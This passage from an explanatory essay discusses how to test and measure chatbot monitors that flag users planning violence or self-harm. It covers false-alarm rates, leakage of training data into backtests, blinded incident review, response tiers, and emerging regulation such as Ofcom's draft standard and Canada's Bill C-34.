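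The test needs two groups of harmless accounts. One should contain users who made threats, asked about weapons or wrote about suicide, with no known harm afterwards, to show whether the monitor can tell them from attackers. The other should be a random sample of real accounts, to show how many alerts the monitor would raise in ordinary use. Invented conversations can't replace real ones, because the detector that Sheta and colleagues tuned on invented conversations flagged more than 90% of real harmless conversations.

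The random sample has to be very large. If the monitor flags none of 10,000 harmless accounts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.03% (at the 95% confidence level). Among a billion users, that would mean about 300,000 people wrongly flagged.

Reviewers should then judge the flagged accounts without knowing the outcomes, to reduce hindsight bias. This won't work if they recognise a case from the news.

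### When the model has read about the attack

An AI model trained after an attack may recognise it too. Its training text probably includes news reports about the attacker, and for Tumbler Ridge it may soon include the chats themselves, because a judge has ordered their release on 8 December. Removing names from the test file would help, but an unusual detail could still identify the attack.

Telling the model to ignore information from after a cutoff date only partly solves the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions from forecasting contests and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Without that instruction, the models did much better on events that their training data could have covered than on later ones. The instruction removed 48% of that gap.

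The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data could have included the answers, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions whose answers neither could have seen. When the models wrote out their reasoning, about 98% of the texts mentioned nothing from after the permitted date, but the forecasts still benefited from later information. A company therefore can't rule out leakage by reading its monitor's explanations.

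Even a faint memory can make a monitor look good. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the effect with a simple formula:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where *w* runs from 0 (no memory of the outcome) to 1 (complete memory). Suppose an honest monitor would have given a future attacker a 1% chance of violence. With *w* at 0.3, it gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1, or about 31%, and most companies would want an alert at that level. The formula is an assumption about how leakage works, but it explains why the worst distortion should come from outcomes that surprised people and then received a lot of coverage. Notorious attacks fit that description, and they are also the cases a company is most likely to test.

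Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's results on cases from before and after its training ended is an unreliable way to check for memorised answers. They gave five leading models only questions settled after their training, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, because models know more about the period close to their training. They instead look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff date, or compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes.

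For a single famous attack, the safest choice is a model released before it happened. Paleka and colleagues recommend relying on the release date because the training cutoffs that companies state are only approximate. One version of GPT-4o denied knowing of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023, but gave the right date in November when its instructions put its cutoff in that month, a month later than the official one. (It might have guessed.)

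Testing an old model doesn't show how well today's monitor works, though. For that, a company needs cases that never became widely known, such as attempted attacks it heard about only from the police. They also can't be cases its engineers used to write the monitor's rules, because people can fit a rule to a past attack just as a model can memorise one.

### What a standard should measure

A realistic standard would need at least six measures. Some are already used for various kinds of detectors, and the others are inferences from the cases.

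| Measure | What the company would report | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity by type of threat | Share of attackers flagged, and separately the share of users who harmed themselves | Existing measure, split because the base rates differ |
| False alarms | Harmless users flagged per million users in a year | Existing measure, restated as a count |
| Precision | Share of cases that were dangerous after the software, after human review and among referrals | Existing measure, applied to each stage |
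| Lead time | Share of attackers flagged at least a day, a week and a month before the attack | Existing measure in tests of health monitors |
| Reviewer workload | Cases per reviewer, minutes per case and longest wait | Inferred from Fort Hood |
| Recognition of returning users | Share of returning banned users whom the company recognises, and number of people it wrongly links to a ban | Inferred from Tumbler Ridge |

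A test has to measure sensitivity separately for each threat because suicidal users vastly outnumber attackers. If the monitor in the earlier example of a billion users had missed all 100 attackers instead of finding 90, its combined sensitivity would have fallen only from 90.00% to 89.99%.

The company should publish counts along with percentages. A monitor that catches 16 of 20 known attackers has a sensitivity of 80% in the test, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 56% to 94%.

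Cheon and colleagues distinguish the original conversation, detection by software, human review, referral, and later use of the chat in court. Measuring precision after each stage would show where harmless people leave the process. Cheon and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Christakis, who notes that companies mostly do not disclose their error rates.

*Accuracy*, the share of all decisions that are correct, would be a poor replacement for these measures, as it was for the suicide models. If 100 of a billion users are attackers, a monitor that never raises an alert has an accuracy of 99.99999%. A monitor that finds 90 of the attackers but wrongly flags a million other users has a lower accuracy, 99.9%.

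Requiring a company to catch every attacker isn't a usable standard, because the company could meet it by flagging everyone. A test of realistic size also couldn't prove that a more selective monitor meets it. A monitor that caught all 20 attackers in a test might still miss as many as one in seven in future. A usable standard has to limit both missed attackers and mistaken referrals. It might require a company to flag 60% of attackers at least a week before they attack, while referring no more than two harmless users per million each year. These numbers are invented, and the right ones depend on how much harm a mistaken referral does.

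### Matching the response to the evidence

OpenAI has introduced or announced all the responses below, which range from replying more carefully to referring a case to the police. Matching each response to a level of evidence is partly inference, but the last row follows the conditions that Cheon and colleagues propose for referrals.

| Evidence | Response | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| A few weak cues that might fit together | A more careful reply, or an offer of help | Nobody outside the chat |
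| Several cues that fit together, or one serious remark | Human review of the relevant history | Trained reviewers |
| Clear intent to attack, with an identifiable target and an imminent date, or with concrete preparations and a realistic chance of success | Referral | The police |

The first row resembles a measure OpenAI announced in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. It also reports that OpenAI will restrict detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks for everybody. That restriction doesn't depend on detecting anyone, so it also covers attackers the monitor misses, but historians and journalists lose the information too.

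The invented user brings ChatGPT a grievance in March, a question about a reception desk in April and a letter to his sister in May. In March and April, ChatGPT should simply answer him. By May, if the system has kept the earlier cues, ChatGPT could help with the letter and also ask why he wants to put his papers in order. If he replies that he is having an operation next week, most of the concern disappears, and the monitor should record that too.

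Suppose he replies instead that after June none of it will matter, and that his manager will regret what he did. ChatGPT should offer him help, and a reviewer should read the earlier conversations. The reviewer would find a grievance, a possible place and a vague threat. That is still not enough for the police, because the user may be planning to resign. The reviewer should keep the case open, so that the user's later messages go to someone who knows about the earlier ones. San Diego's reviewers never did this with Hasan's e-mails. If the user writes in June that he has bought a gun and will be at the office on Monday, that is enough for the police, because they would know the target, the weapon and the day.

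He might also stop writing in May and attack in June. Under these rules, the company would have offered help and read his chats but told nobody, and critics would say afterwards that it had all the evidence it needed. The rules allow that risk because far more people with the same three cues are having operations, changing jobs or making wills than are planning an attack.

ChatGPT's question in May could produce better evidence than months of waiting. But OpenAI would have to tell users in advance that their answers can lead to human review, and some users would then confide less.

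### Reviewing an incident

After an attack, investigators can apply most of the same precautions. The Webster Commission reconstructed what the FBI's databases would have shown on particular dates. The experiments on hindsight support hiding the outcome from reviewers. The order of the steps below and their use for chatbots are inferences.

1. Preserve the chats, alerts and reviewers' notes, along with the software and rules in force at the time.
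2. Reconstruct, day by day, what the software and each reviewer had seen.
3. Find the other accounts that had caused as much concern by the same date, and establish what is known about their users.
4. Give a mixture of these accounts to experienced reviewers who don't know the outcomes. Allow them the same time and tools as the original reviewers had, and ask what they would do.
5. Compare the original decision with their answers and with the rules, and estimate what a different response could have achieved.
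6. Only then use the outcome to propose changes, and test the changes on cases that did not inspire them.

Investigators should write down their findings at step 5 before anyone starts step 6. Otherwise they can easily fault the reviewers for not following a sensible rule that was proposed only after the incident.

OpenAI's claim that its new criteria would have led it to report the Tumbler Ridge account belongs to step 6. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company had banned 20,000 accounts for violent content, and that five of their users, including the Tumbler Ridge attacker, later attacked someone. It applies its old rule and two possible new ones to the accounts as they stood on the day of each ban:

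| Rule | Accounts referred | Tumbler Ridge attacker referred? | Other attackers referred (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | No | 1 |
| New, narrow | 400 | Yes | 2 |
| New, broad | 8,000 | Yes | 3 |

OpenAI could truthfully say that either new rule would have caught her, but a fair comparison leaves out the case that may have inspired the rule. Without her, the narrow rule catches one more attacker than the old rule and adds about 360 referrals. The broad rule catches one more attacker than the narrow rule and adds another 7,600 referrals. Most people would probably prefer the narrow rule, but with only four other attackers, a difference of one could easily be chance. The new criteria would also apply to accounts that nobody had banned, so the true number of referrals would be higher.

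OpenAI could fill in the column for referrals by applying the new criteria to its old bans and counting how many would have been referred. It wouldn't need to know what happened to the users. The count would show whether the new rule is closer to the narrow one or the broad one, which is unclear from the company's letter to the Canadian government.

### Prevented attacks and unknown outcomes

If a flag counts as correct only when an attack follows, prevented attacks are recorded as false alarms. A monitor that flagged ten people about to attack would have a recorded precision of zero if police stopped all ten in time. Counting every referral as a prevented attack would be just as misleading.

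The company could publish a range instead. Suppose that, out of 200 referrals, police find weapons or other clear preparations for an attack in 30, find a harmless explanation in 90, and can't settle the remaining 80. Precision is then between 15% and 55%. The Brazilian farmer would be among the 80, unless a court established what he intended. Even the 30 would include some uncertain cases, because people sometimes abandon their preparations.

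For milder responses, a company could measure prevention more directly by comparing users who score just above the threshold for human review with those just below it. The two groups should be very similar, so a difference in how often they later harm themselves would suggest that the review had an effect. Zhang and Stadie use the same reasoning when they look for a jump at the training cutoff. Attacks are too rare for this comparison, but suicide attempts might be common enough.

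Testing a monitor would still require the company to know what happened to the users, and it usually doesn't. Most people whose chats cause concern stop writing, change chatbots or carry on with their lives, and nobody tells the company which. It hears about an attacker it missed only if the police or journalists connect the person to an account.

A monitor looks more sensitive than it is when the company learns the outcomes of a larger share of the cases it referred than of the cases it missed. Suppose a company refers 40 of 100 dangerous users and learns how all 40 cases ended, but hears about only 20 of the 60 it missed. It would calculate the monitor's sensitivity as 40 out of 60, or 67%, when the true figure is 40%.

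Independent researchers could reduce the error by matching a sample of accounts with court and death records. This would require strict legal controls, because the researchers would need people's real names and very private chats, and it would work badly for accounts with false details. A less intrusive check is to have reviewers read a random sample of chats that the software did not flag. They would find cues the software missed but would not learn whether an attack followed, and they might read thousands of chats before finding one serious cue.

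### No required detection rate, and OpenAI's promised report

No law, regulator or standards body appears to set a minimum rate at which companies must detect threats of violence in chatbot conversations. Britain has come closest, with a draft accuracy standard that Ofcom, the communications regulator, prepared in May. The draft, included in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), covers tools that detect terrorism content in public posts, or child sexual abuse material in public or private ones. It does not cover tools that detect a chatbot user's private plan to attack an office.

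Under the draft, a tool must score at least 80 out of 100 for its performance measurements. The score reflects the quality of the evidence that the developer submits, not the tool's detection rate. Each answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations and 0 if it is inadequate or misleading. If there were four questions, three robust answers and one limited one would give 16 points out of 20, or 80%. The developer must measure the tool's false-alarm rate, but the draft sets no maximum for it. The government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September.

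Ofcom considered having independent testers run competing tools on the same data, and proposed measures that included its own versions of accuracy and F1. It decided against making such tests compulsory, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The National Crime Agency also asked for test data with a stated ratio of harmless to illegal material. Ofcom did not require a ratio, but it accepted that test data should ideally be mostly harmless, because most of what the tools will scan is harmless. For rare threats in chats, that principle matters more than any pass mark, because precision depends heavily on the base rate.

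Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to adopt crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. The head of an AI safety group says the bill's effect depends on details still to be settled (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in late September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). Requiring companies to have a protocol would not show how well it works.

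For now, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, and the company promises a new one every six months. Rijo reports that it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, describe policy changes, and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing error rates, the number of banned accounts or a breakdown of referrals by country.

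OpenAI could already publish some of the most useful figures, which don't depend on what users did later: the number of alerts per million users, the share that reviewers dismiss, how long cases wait, and how many banned users it has caught coming back. It could also choose its anonymised examples at random from all reviewed cases, including those it decided not to report. Examples picked by the company would probably be its successes. Publishing sensitivity and lead time would take longer, because OpenAI would first have to run a backtest and find out what happened to more of its users.
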